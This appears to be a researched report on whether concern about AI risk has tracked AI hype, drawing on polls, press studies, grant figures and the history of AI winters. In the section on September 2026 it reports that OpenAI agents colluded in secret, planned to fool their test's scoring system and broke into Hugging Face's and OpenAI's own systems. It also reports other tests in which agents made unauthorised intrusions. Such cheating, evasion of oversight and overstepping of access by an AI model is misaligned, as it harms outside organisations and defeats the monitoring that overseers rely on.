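A dollar that keeps a good team together during a slowdown pays for research now and retains people who can use more money later. If the second benefit doubled the value of a dollar under slow progress, the donor in the original two-state example with η equal to 1 should hold 1.5 times as much wealth under fast progress as under slow progress, instead of three times as much.

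## Has concern about AI risk followed AI hype?

If hype drives concern about AI risk, the two should have risen and fallen together in the past. This can be checked using newspaper coverage, opinion polls, research papers and grants. These measures can differ because they involve different people. A voter may fear AI but rank it below every other issue, and a foundation may double its grants after newspapers have turned to other subjects.

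Hype itself is hard to measure. Product launches, the amount of press coverage and share prices are only rough signs of it.

### Newspapers and company reports

Fast and Horvitz (2017), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, collected the more than three million articles that the *New York Times* published between 1986 and mid-2016. They extracted every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all, and paid three online workers to rate each one on how closely it concerned AI and how optimistic it was about AI's future. The workers also marked which hopes and fears each paragraph expressed, using a list that included better healthcare and people losing control of powerful AI systems.

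AI's share of the newspaper's articles fell when the second AI winter began in 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period. Pessimistic articles multiplied along with optimistic ones after 2009, as hype critics would expect.

The fear of losing control of AI grew faster than coverage of AI. The percentage of AI articles that mentioned this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the 2010s. Fast and Horvitz also trained software on the newspaper paragraphs, ran it on Reddit posts, and found that the same fear became more common there between 2010 and 2015.

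The newspaper mentioned the fear too rarely to show whether it faded during the winter, which would be a better test. The workers found 231 mentions in thirty years, an average of fewer than eight a year. Some of those were probably mistakes, because Fast and Horvitz accepted a label even if only one of the three workers had ticked it. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labelled paragraphs did not express the concern. In the mid-1990s, a few articles could have changed a year's result. The complaint that AI was making too little progress, by contrast, peaked in 1988.

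It is also unclear why coverage took off in 2009. Fast and Horvitz mention the revival of neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar in California, where computer scientists debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz co-chaired the panel that held the meeting. If the story contributed to the boom in coverage, a warning from researchers helped start it.

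More recent press studies show that alarming coverage of AI is often about risks other than misalignment. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to sort the harms described in articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Social, economic and environmental risks were the most common overall, while right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious people misusing AI. More coverage of these risks would not necessarily help alignment research. Allaham and colleagues compared countries and outlets but not years, so their results don't show whether any of these worries followed hype.

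Company reports show a clearer pattern over time. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) ran a similar search on 9,821 annual reports from companies listed in Britain. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 9.8% in 2023. It jumped to 30.4% in 2024, the first full reporting cycle after the launch of ChatGPT, and reached 41.2% in 2025.

Concern in these reports seems to have followed excitement, but most of the concern was shallow. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports explained how a risk from AI might arise and what the company was doing about it. Across all six years, seven reports described harm that AI had already caused.

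### Opinion polls

Our World in Data notes that long-run, comparable polls on AI are rare, but three pollsters have repeatedly asked Americans a relevant question since at least 2023. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives the share of adults who feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) gives the share who think AI does more harm than good.

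The third question, the closest to AI safety, is YouGov's on how concerned people are that AI will cause the end of the human race. Its first poll, of 20,810 adults, found 19% very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. MarketingProfs reports 36% for the two groups combined in late 2024, and YouGov (2025) reports two figures for 2025. The latest figure, from 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, is half of Americans in September 2026.

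| Year | Concerned that AI will end the human race | More concerned than excited about AI | AI does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | – | 37% | – |
| 2022 | – | 38% | – |
| 2023 | 46% | 52% | 40% |
| 2024 | 36% (late in the year) | 51% | – |
| 2025 | 37% (March), 43% (June) | 50% | 31% |
| 2026 | about 50% (September) | 52% (June) | 39% |

The jump in the middle column between 2022 and 2023 is the best evidence in these polls for a link between concern and excitement about AI, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But the proportion of the public who felt more excited than concerned fell from 18% in 2021 to 9% in 2026. The industry's promises may have frightened people without making them more enthusiastic.

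Fear of extinction dropped ten points between 2023 and late 2024, even as AI systems kept improving, and then recovered. The belief that AI does more harm than good also fell and recovered. These drops suggest that concern does not simply rise with AI capabilities.

Americans can also be worried about AI without expecting much progress. In a YouGov (2026) poll that ended on 2 April, 46% expected AI's effects on society to be negative. Yet 34% thought AI was already better than professionals at creating software, and only 37% thought it would be better in ten years. For scientific research, the figures were 26% and 28%. A frightened minority could still have much higher expectations. In the late 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, 13 points more than the public as a whole.

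Fear of AI has risen since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals who are concerned rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. Both groups saw the same product launches and accidents, so politics must also affect how people respond to them.

Few people who feared extinction from AI treated it as a political priority, at least before autumn 2026. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in May and June. While 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, only 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

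### Research papers

The number of papers on AI safety depends on what counts as one. In the British company reports, a search for any mention of AI risk found ten times as many reports as a search for substantive discussion. A count of papers that contain the word "safety" could likewise be too high, because researchers have reason to mention whatever funders currently favour.

The share of AI papers that are about safety can also move differently from the number of safety papers. Suppose AI researchers publish 10,000 papers in a quiet year, 200 of them on safety, and 25,000 in a boom year, 500 of them on safety. The share is 2% in both years, but the number of safety papers is two and a half times as high in the boom year. If the boom then ended and safety research shrank more slowly than the rest of AI research, its share would rise while the number of safety papers fell. Persistence depends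 on the amount of safety research, so a rising share after a crash would be poor evidence that safety research was healthy.

Papers also appear long after researchers have chosen a topic and found funding, so a peak in publications may reflect the mood of an earlier year. Grants are a faster guide to whether concern is following hype.

### Grants

The older funding figures come from different sources and cover different spending. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, estimated that the whole field spent about $9 million in 2017. The careers charity 80,000 Hours estimated that donors in effective altruism spent about $40 million in 2019. The remaining figures are for the field's largest funder, Coefficient Giving.

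| Year | Amount | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | about $9m | The whole field |
| 2019 | about $40m | Donors in effective altruism |
| 2023 | about $46m | The largest funder, from its public grants database |
| 2024 | $168m | The largest funder, by its own account |
| 2025 | $351m | The same |
| 2026 | over $1bn | The same, as a forecast |

The jump between 2023 and 2024 is partly due to a change of definition, because the later figures include security work and training for new researchers. The public database is also incomplete. The last three rows are comparable with each other and show a roughly sixfold rise in two years.

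This funder's giving grew while the public's fear of extinction was falling in 2023 and 2024, so it was not following public opinion. It seems to have followed AI itself more closely. Its reasons for expecting transformative AI sooner include rapid progress in capabilities and AI companies' growing revenue. Revenue is better evidence than a promise because customers have actually paid. But a funder that spends more because revenue is rising should, to be consistent, treat the issue as a little less urgent when revenue stalls, as OpenAI's did in the autumn of 2026.

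Coefficient Giving also expects a wave of new donors, and wants AI safety organisations to be ready for them. It thinks money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. Many of the expected donors hold shares in Anthropic or OpenAI, so high valuations can increase today's grants before the new donors have given anything.

Part of the growth comes from a simpler approval process. Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. It approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face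 the month before, which may have encouraged some of these grants, but Coefficient Giving does not list the breach among its reasons for spending more.

### Concern before the boom

Some people worried about advanced AI when doing so brought little money or attention. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000 with money from the donors Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute is an imperfect counterexample to the idea that concern follows hype, because it originally aimed to hasten the arrival of very intelligent machines. It had turned to their dangers by about 2005, some four years before *New York Times* coverage of AI began to rise quickly. The institute depended on a couple of donors, so its survival suggests that a small organisation can last without hype but is not evidence that a field of thousands of people could.

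Larger funders came later. Alexander Berger, who heads Coefficient Giving, told Smith that the organisation took up AI safety about ten years ago, when people found the subject "really weird". Its staff reasoned that such a large outcome deserved attention even if it was unlikely. 80,000 Hours did not wait for public agreement either, and has ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016.

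But AI was already fashionable in 2016. Press coverage had been climbing steeply for more than six years, and researchers were excited about neural networks. These funders were early compared with the public, but not with the technology industry. They are also the ones people remember. Donors who became worried about AI in 2005 and lost interest by 2008 would have left little trace, so early concern may look more durable than it was.

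### The disappointment after GPT-5

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-5 made him feel "useless relative to the AI". When the model came out in August 2025, it had a series of technical faults. OpenAI also angered users by suddenly cutting off its older models, a decision it quickly reversed. GPT-5 achieved record benchmark scores, but many people found it worse than its predecessors in everyday use.

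White House officials took this as a victory over people who worried about AI. David Sacks, President Trump's chief adviser on AI, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI harmful and "now effectively proven wrong".

For an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the journalist Garrison Lovely then interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Most expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, Lovely reports in Obsolete, but they remained committed to their work. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, pointed out that forecasts had moved much further in the other direction since ChatGPT. Experts who once thought AGI was many decades away now mostly said it would take between a few years and 20 years.

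They worried more about politics. Daniel Kokotajlo said that AI policy "seems to be getting worse". Several feared that Washington's reaction would endanger recent gains, such as California's SB 53, the first major American law on AI safety.

These interviews offer only limited support for the view that concern does not depend on forecast dates. Lovely chose people known for their concern, many of whom had built careers on it, and their forecasts had barely changed. Someone who moves an estimate from 2029 to 2031 has little reason to change careers, whereas a move to 2060 would have been a much harder test of the view.

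Public concern barely changed either. In YouGov's polls, 47% of Americans expected AI to affect society negatively in June 2025 and 46% did in April 2026, though concern could have dipped in the autumn and recovered between the two polls. In November 2025, three months after the launch, Coefficient Giving awarded Redwood Research $36 million. The disappointment clearly weakened safety advocates only in the White House, where Sacks and Krishnan may have been looking for a reason to dismiss them.

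The disappointment over GPT-5 was also mild by historical standards. Companies kept building data centres and better models soon followed, so researchers, donors and the public had little time to lose interest.

### The surge of September 2026

The breach at Hugging Face began with a testing mistake. In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents a set of hacking exercises, about a third of which were accidentally impossible. According to 80,000 Hours, around 1,200 of the agents found a way to exchange messages and tried to work out how to cheat. They expected the scoring system to catch them, so they looked for a way to fool it. About 700 took part in an attack on Hugging Face, where they believed they would find the details they needed. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, after other agents had broken into its own computers, and confirmed its responsibility two days later.

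Reactions followed over the next seven weeks. A total of 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the means to slow AI development deliberately. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and reported three intrusions into real companies. Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents in one of its tests had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold. On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI.

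Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" by 2030. The post had more than 115 million views within a day or so, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon left two months before he would have owned any of his Anthropic shares, so he no longer had the usual financial motive to exaggerate what the company's technology could do.

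Senior colleagues still at Anthropic publicly agreed with him. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, as saying "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligent systems. The writer Cal Newport found these replies more shocking than the resignation.

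*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares Coxon's post with two earlier ones by other insiders. Jan Leike's post when he left OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's when he left Anthropic in February 2026 drew about one million. All three gave much the same warning, so its content can't explain why Coxon's audience was so much larger.

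Lichtenberg suggests that anger about data centres had prepared the public to worry about AI risk. Opposition to data centres became a majority view in February and March 2026, just as Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing. People who already resented AI companies over electricity bills may have been readier to believe the companies were reckless in other ways.

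Another possibility is an "availability cascade", a term from Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein. People who keep hearing a claim find it more plausible and repeat it, so others hear it more often. Which post starts the process can be a matter of chance. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence of whether he was right.

Attention grew far more than fear did. YouGov's figure of about half in mid-September was roughly seven points higher than in June 2025 but only about four points higher than in 2023. The margin of error on a typical YouGov poll is around four points, so the rise since 2023 could be mostly chance. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported on 30 September that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. The two pollsters asked different questions, so the 23-point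 gap between their figures does not measure a rise in concern over those two weeks. The Quinnipiac respondents were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself.

### Hype, accidents and insiders

Accidents and insiders' warnings explain the events of 2026 better than advertising does. Employees, companies and members of Congress all acted before Coxon resigned, and they gave the breach as their reason. A disappointing product in 2025 had not noticeably reduced concern among researchers or the public. The warnings also did not work well as marketing. Investors sold AI shares after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on 12 September for AI companies to slow down and Altman agreed.

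But an accident like the one at Hugging Face also demonstrates what AI can do. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reports that Altman was in Washington a week after OpenAI's disclosure, pushing for the speedy release of the company's latest model, which had carried out the hack. The ability to break into another company's servers is both alarming and impressive. People who became more worried after the breach may have been reacting to the loss of control, the skill involved, or both.

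Coxon's resignation came at almost the same time as the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* of 15 September covered both. Something similar happened in 2023, when ChatGPT was new and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. In both years, the public heard excitement and warnings about AI at the same time.

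Insiders' warnings don't always attract a large audience by themselves, as the examples of Leike and Sharma show. Accidents and insiders may determine what people hear about AI risk, but the number of people listening may depend on excitement about AI. If so, fewer people might hear about an accident during a downturn.

The history since 2009 can't show whether concern about AI risk has followed AI hype, because both have grown at once. AI systems have improved, AI companies have become more valuable, newspapers have written more about AI, and donors have given more to AI safety. Quantities that all rise for years will appear related whether or not one causes another. The only long fall in these records, between 1987 and 1995, came when hardly anyone wrote about losing control of AI.

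A serious accident during a long slump would be much more informative. If fear and funding rose then, hype could not be the cause. A slump without accidents would test whether fear and funding fall when hype does, provided that pollsters asked the same people every few months what they expected AI to do and how much they feared it.

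## What earlier AI winters did to research money and careers

AI research has had long declines in funding and interest before. Hardly any of the people affected worked on AI's dangers, so their experience is only indirect evidence about AI safety research. But it shows who lost their grants, who kept their jobs and how an unpopular idea could survive for decades.

*A Brief History of AI* (Toosi, Saboury and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual account of two winters. Critical reports led the American and British governments to cut AI funding in the 1970s, and the market for commercial AI collapsed after a second boom in the 1980s. The historian Thomas Haigh accepts only the second winter. In *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM, he argues that the field as a whole grew quickly in the 1970s, though a few famous laboratories may have suffered.

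### The disputed winter of the 1970s

In 1971 Britain's Science Research Council approached James Lighthill, an applied mathematician, about reviewing AI research. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Lighthill presented his findings as the view of a lay person who had spent two months reading and talking to researchers. The Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025) explains that he thought work on factory automation had produced tangible gains and that computers had helped psychologists and neurologists. He saw little value in the more ambitious work between these two areas, which aimed at a general science of machine intelligence. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025) quotes his verdict that no discovery in the field had yet "produced the major impact that was then promised".

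The review was less independent than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, used Lighthill's papers to show that the council had steered him from the start. Haigh goes further, saying the council wanted a justification for withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI group in Britain. Lighthill divided up the field much as Michie had in an earlier report for the same council. Michie had drawn it as a dumbbell, with computer science at one end, brain research at the other and a question mark on the bar between them. Lighthill proposed ending funding for the area the bar represented.

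Michie was sidelined and took early retirement in 1982. That year Lighthill, who was not a neutral judge, claimed that his report had "greatly helped AI work at Edinburgh to flourish", because the university had reorganised the research without Michie. Two other scientists who reviewed British AI in 1982 recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, which suggests that the group had survived but was short of people and equipment.

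The American cuts had a different cause. Haigh notes reports that in the 1960s the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) outspent all the world's other AI funders combined. Most of this money went to MIT and Stanford, without competitive review or any promise of specific results. The Vietnam War made Congress uneasy about military influence on universities, and in 1973 Congress barred ARPA from funding work with no direct military use. The agency, renamed DARPA, began asking researchers for timetables and deliverables. AI laboratories would have faced this change even if they had kept all their promises.

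Haigh checked whether people left the field by looking at membership in the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). The group grew from 1,241 members in 1973, when Lighthill's report came out, to 3,500 by mid-1978, although these were supposedly the worst years of the winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the main international AI conference in 1977.

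Joining a society costs little, so these figures are better evidence of interest than of jobs or funding. Many of the new members may have been students, since American universities awarded six times as many computer science degrees in 1980–81 as they had ten years earlier. Still, the near tripling of membership makes it hard to describe the field as collapsing.

Machine translation suffered a much clearer collapse. The field was small and relied heavily on military money, so it had no protection when American funding dried up after a government-sponsored panel published a damning report in 1966.

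### The winter of the late 1980s

The boom of the 1980s was built on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's decisions. Engineers interviewed the specialist, wrote down the knowledge as rules, and corrected the rules when the program made mistakes. The best-known example, XCON, began with 480 rules and turned customers' computer orders into manufacturing plans at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC estimated that XCON and a related program cut its costs by over $40 million a year. Toosi and colleagues estimate that the AI industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions by the end of the decade.

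Governments also invested in AI. Japan planned to spend more than $1.3 billion over ten years. Fear of Japanese competition helped American researchers argue for public money, and in 1983 DARPA launched its Strategic Computing Initiative. The agency promised Congress military applications, including self-driving vehicles.

Expert systems needed specialists to maintain them. Haigh reports in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* (Communications of the ACM) that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems and their rules. Few other companies could afford such a team, especially after the boom had driven up the wages of AI specialists. Sales slumped and investors stopped backing start-ups.

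Two companies founded by MIT researchers sold expensive workstations with processors designed for Lisp, the main AI programming language. Once ordinary computers could run AI programs well enough, few customers needed a special machine. The computer scientist James Hendler, whose account Wilson summarises, counts the rapid fall in hardware prices among the causes of the winter.

At the end of 1987 DARPA abandoned its self-driving vehicle, the flagship project of its Strategic Computing programme. DARPA's leaders later redirected computer research towards fast numerical calculation, partly because the vehicle had disappointed them and partly because the Reagan administration had cut budgets. Some of the work survived the programme. Speech recognition had gone well, and DARPA-funded research on vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

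Hendler also blames the American funding cuts of the 1970s. He thinks they took five to ten years to have their full effect because researchers first finished already approved projects. The delay is plausible, and something similar happened with fuel cells. But by 1983 the government was again putting large amounts of money into AI, so the earlier cuts can explain little of a slump that began about four years later.

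How long the winter lasted depends on what one measures.

| Measure | Peak, or last good year | Lowest point | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of *New York Times* articles | About 1987 | 1995 | Steep rise from late 2009 |
| Combined attendance at AI conferences | 1986 | About 1999 | Complete by the early 2010s |
| Mentions of "artificial intelligence" in English-language books | Late 1980s | Under a third of the peak in 2010, and still falling | After 2010 |
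| Turing Awards, computer science's highest honour, for AI | 1994 | None from 1995 to 2010 | 2011 |

Universities changed much less than companies. In *Between the Booms* (Communications of the ACM), Haigh reports no evidence that AI courses disappeared or that established professors left in large numbers. In 1991 the ACM and another professional society made AI one of ten subjects that every computer science student should study. But grants became harder to get, which meant fewer places for doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers. The winter therefore hurt people starting their careers more than those with permanent posts.

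The slump was also less global than English-language histories imply. In South Korea, AI funding and publications rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s.

### New names, new fields and other people's money

In 1984, at the height of the boom, the Yale professor Drew McDermott told a conference what a crash might look like. Start-ups would fail, governments would lose interest, and "everybody hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". By the end of the decade, much of this was happening.

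Some of the renaming was almost purely cosmetic. Companies that sold rule-based programs as expert systems in the 1980s sold the same basic idea as "business logic" in the 1990s. Researchers called their work "informatics", "analytics", "machine learning" or "pattern recognition". A fall in projects labelled AI therefore exaggerates how much research stopped. The same problem would arise after a crash today if safety researchers relabelled their work as "reliability" or "security".

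Renaming also has drawbacks. People who work under different names go to different conferences and may stop seeing one another as colleagues. In 2011 the chair of the main European AI conference invited machine-learning specialists onto its programme committee and found that few were interested. A new name can also change the work, because funders expect proposals to match the name. A team that studies whether AI might escape human control could call this security research, but its funder might then expect it to spend more time on hackers.

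Other people moved to a neighbouring field. Peter Hart worked on a pioneering robot project at the Stanford Research Institute until its ARPA money ran out. He kept using his AI skills, first building an expert system for geologists and then running an AI laboratory for the oilfield company Schlumberger. In 1983 he co-founded an expert-systems company, shortly before the industry's boom and bust. Terry Winograd, who wrote one of the most admired AI programs of the 1970s, came to doubt the approach and left AI for software design.

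Researchers were safest working for someone who wanted the result and didn't care whether it counted as AI. IBM began research on speech recognition in the 1970s because it hoped to create a new market for its large computers. Nobody there thought of the work as AI, so AI's reputation didn't affect it. The team gave up on writing rules of grammar and trained statistical models on huge amounts of text, including 100 million words of legal documents from an antitrust case. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech with a vocabulary of 5,000 words.

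A funder of this kind pays only for what it can use. An AI company in a slump would still want to know whether its product gives customers false information, but it would have less reason to fund research on systems more capable than any it could afford to build.

### Neural networks from 1969 to 2012

Today's AI comes from research on neural networks, which most AI specialists had dismissed by the 1970s. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt invented an early neural network, the perceptron, and built a version in the late 1950s with American military money. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and switches on if the total is above a threshold. During training, it adjusts the weights to reduce its mistakes. Rosenblatt's machine had a 400-pixel camera and 512 adjustable weights.

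Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed in their 1969 book *Perceptrons* that a network with a single layer of weights can't learn some very simple patterns, such as switching on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

- With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the perceptron must stay off, so t is at least 0.
- With one input on, the perceptron must switch on, so w₁ and w₂ are each greater than t.
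- With both inputs on, the total is w₁ + w₂, which is greater than 2t and therefore greater than t. The perceptron switches on when it should stay off.

No choice of weights avoids this, but adding another layer does. However, researchers then needed a way to work out which of the many weights had caused a mistake.

The rival approach, in which programmers wrote explicit rules for handling symbols, took over the field. According to *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (Chauvet, 2018), supporters of this approach had almost undisputed control of research money, graduate programmes, journals and conferences in the 1970s and early 1980s. A leading 1983 textbook dismissed neural networks in two sentences.

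Neural networks survived because people could also study them outside computer science departments. Engineers working on pattern recognition had their own research community. Psychologists wanted models of the brain and cared little about what AI professors thought. In 1986 the psychologist David Rumelhart, with Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams, published a training method called back-propagation. It works backwards from a network's error to calculate how much to change each weight, so it can train networks with several layers. Hinton had studied AI at Edinburgh, whose AI research Lighthill had attacked.

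The first big practical success for neural networks began with the US Postal Service, which wanted machines to read handwritten ZIP codes and gave Bell Labs examples for training a network. By 1996, a system based on this work was reading bank cheques commercially. Its creators included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. Even so, neural networks remained marginal until the 2010s. Much of the important work came from four groups, led by Hinton in Toronto, LeCun in New York, Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber in Lugano, Switzerland.

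In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which helps scientists at different universities work together, started a programme on neural computation under Hinton. Its members kept their university posts, so the institute did not have to build a laboratory or pay full salaries. In 2009 Hinton and two graduate students took a few months to match a speech recognition system that Microsoft had been developing for more than ten years. In 2012 Hinton and two other students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, easily won a major image recognition contest with a network called AlexNet, a victory that set off the present boom.

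Neural-network research could continue on little money because others were paying for the expensive parts. Universities employed the professors to teach as well as to do research. Organisations such as the Postal Service had already collected useful data. AlexNet ran on graphics processors, which had become a cheap source of computing power without any help from neural-network researchers. Researchers could also test many of the ideas on a small network that recognises ten digits.

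But low spending probably also slowed the work, and historians remember this line of research because it eventually succeeded. Artificial life, the study of computer programs that reproduce and evolve, was fashionable in the early 1990s and then faded as a field. A few committed people can keep an idea alive for decades whether or not it is a good one. Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as rules for a computer, started in the 1980s and has accumulated 30 million rules without achieving its original aim.

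### A model of boom and bust

Could another winter arise simply from the way investment works? Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, built a mathematical model to find out. Coefficient Giving, under its old name of Open Philanthropy, helped pay for the work. The model follows four quantities for each of several related technologies:

- Supply grows in proportion to investment and otherwise decays.
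- Demand grows towards a limit, the size of the market, and falls as customers buy what they want.
- Investment grows in proportion to sales, which equal supply times demand times a rate called α (alpha), and otherwise decays.
- The size of the market grows when demand for related technologies is high compared with demand for this one, at a speed called σ (sigma). It never shrinks.

With a single technology and a fixed market, the outcome depends on α. Supply and demand settle down if α is low, but cycle if it is above about 0.005. In each cycle, strong sales attract investment, which produces more than people want. Sales then fall, and investment dries up until demand recovers.

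Linking the technologies makes the market less stable. Roman and Bertolotti connected ten of them, each to five others. With α at only 0.001, the network settled when σ was 0.001 but went through irregular booms and busts when σ was 0.005. Their formula for a single market suggests why, since the investment rate at which a market becomes unstable is inversely proportional to its size. A market five times as large needs only about a fifth of the rate. In the unstable case, two runs that start almost identically soon diverge completely, and demand eventually collapses to zero.

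Roman and Bertolotti chose the numbers to illustrate these patterns rather than estimating them from data on AI, and they used the same values for every technology. Their main evidence for the unstable case is that it resembles the market for non-fungible tokens, a kind of digital collectible, between 2017 and 2021. Similar curves can have different causes, so this shows only that the mechanism is possible. They don't claim to predict when a winter will come or how bad it would be.

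Their advice also partly conflicts with the model. They want technologies and knowledge to spread more freely, but this would raise σ, and a higher σ pushes the network into boom and bust. They answer that open standards would also make the network less dependent on a few central technologies, which does make it more stable. It is unclear which effect would be stronger for AI.

The model's omissions matter more for the question of persistence. It leaves out universities, researchers' careers, governments that pay for research without expecting sales, and any separate measure of what AI can do. It could not have produced the American law of 1973 or the dispute over Michie's laboratory, and Roman and Bertolotti accept that the winter of the 1980s also had deeper intellectual causes. A collapse to zero is a poor description of AI in the 1990s, when professors still taught it and the post office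 still had a use for it in sorting letters.

### How far the comparison reaches

In June 1972, the year Lighthill submitted his report, Michie brought ten men to a villa on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of intelligent machines. The meeting was the closest thing to AI safety research in the first supposed winter. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found archival records of it. The participants listed dangers that are still familiar, such as "loss of control through inability to understand complex systems" and fierce international competition. They then signed a cautious statement that committed nobody to further work.

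Several participants claimed it was too early for such a discussion. Powell thinks these claims were disingenuous and partly motivated by threats to their funding. If so, fear of losing money made researchers less willing to act on the risks they had identified. This was one small meeting, and Powell also points to the participants' politics. But safety staff at an AI company could feel the same pressure in a downturn, when their employer most needs to reassure investors.

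So little safety research existed during earlier AI winters that their history mostly shows what happens to AI research as a whole. Haigh gives three reasons why early AI was vulnerable to government decisions: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had few products to sell. All three apply to much of AI safety research now. Coefficient Giving supplies most of the grants, and a nonprofit such as Redwood has no teaching income to cover its researchers' salaries. In this respect, the field resembles machine translation in 1966 more than neural networks in 1990.

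AI is in a much stronger position than it was in the 1980s. OpenAI alone takes in far more money than the whole expert-systems industry ever did, so customers would probably keep AI companies in business even if investors panicked. But revenue is not complete protection, since DEC's savings from XCON did not rescue the expert-systems industry. Revenue also protects safety research only if companies choose to spend it on that research or a law requires them to.

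Another difference is access to AI models. A neural-network researcher in 1990 could do useful work on an ordinary university computer. Some alignment research, such as theory and experiments on small models, is still that cheap. But a researcher studying whether the most capable systems hide their mistakes needs to test those systems, and often needs to see their internal workings. The companies that own them can charge for access or refuse it. A university might keep paying a professor's salary through a slump but not pay for this access.

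Neural-network researchers were also under no deadline. AlexNet came 43 years after Minsky and Papert's book, and the delay did little harm to anyone outside the field. If AI safety research shrank to four groups, they might preserve its best ideas, but they would have far too few people to test and apply them if AI progress suddenly sped up again.

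## What sudden losses of funding do to research groups and researchers

AI safety research lost one of its largest donors in a single week in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Customers tried to withdraw money that FTX, once valued at $32 billion, had already spent, invested or given away, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. A year later a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud.

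### The Future Fund

FTX's charitable foundation had opened its Future Fund in late February 2022 to pay for work on humanity's long-term prospects. The fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year and had awarded $160 million by 1 September, according to Fortune (2022). An open call lasted three weeks and drew more than 1,700 applications, and the fund accepted 69. More than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, had their own budgets to give away, and the staff usually reviewed their choices within 72 hours.

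The fund's own figures, from the end of June 2022, show how much went to AI.

| Who chose the grants | All grants and investments | AI grants | Average AI grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168, worth $31m | 60, worth $11m | about $180,000 |
| Staff, from the open call | 69, worth $27m | 15, worth $5m | about $330,000 |
| Staff, on their own initiative | 25, worth $73m | 1, worth $5m | $5m |

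AI received about $20 million of the $132 million total. Most of the AI grants were small and came through regrantors, so those who depended on them were often individuals or new projects with little other funding. By August the AI total had reached roughly $30 million, though this includes money that the fund promised but may never have paid.

Accounts of the collapse often give a much larger figure. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI* cites New York Times reporting that FTX gave or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organisations. But $500 million of that bought shares in Anthropic. Anthropic kept the money, and the managers of the bankrupt FTX, known as its estate, sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. A grant to a charity gives the estate nothing to sell, so the estate has to ask for the money back.

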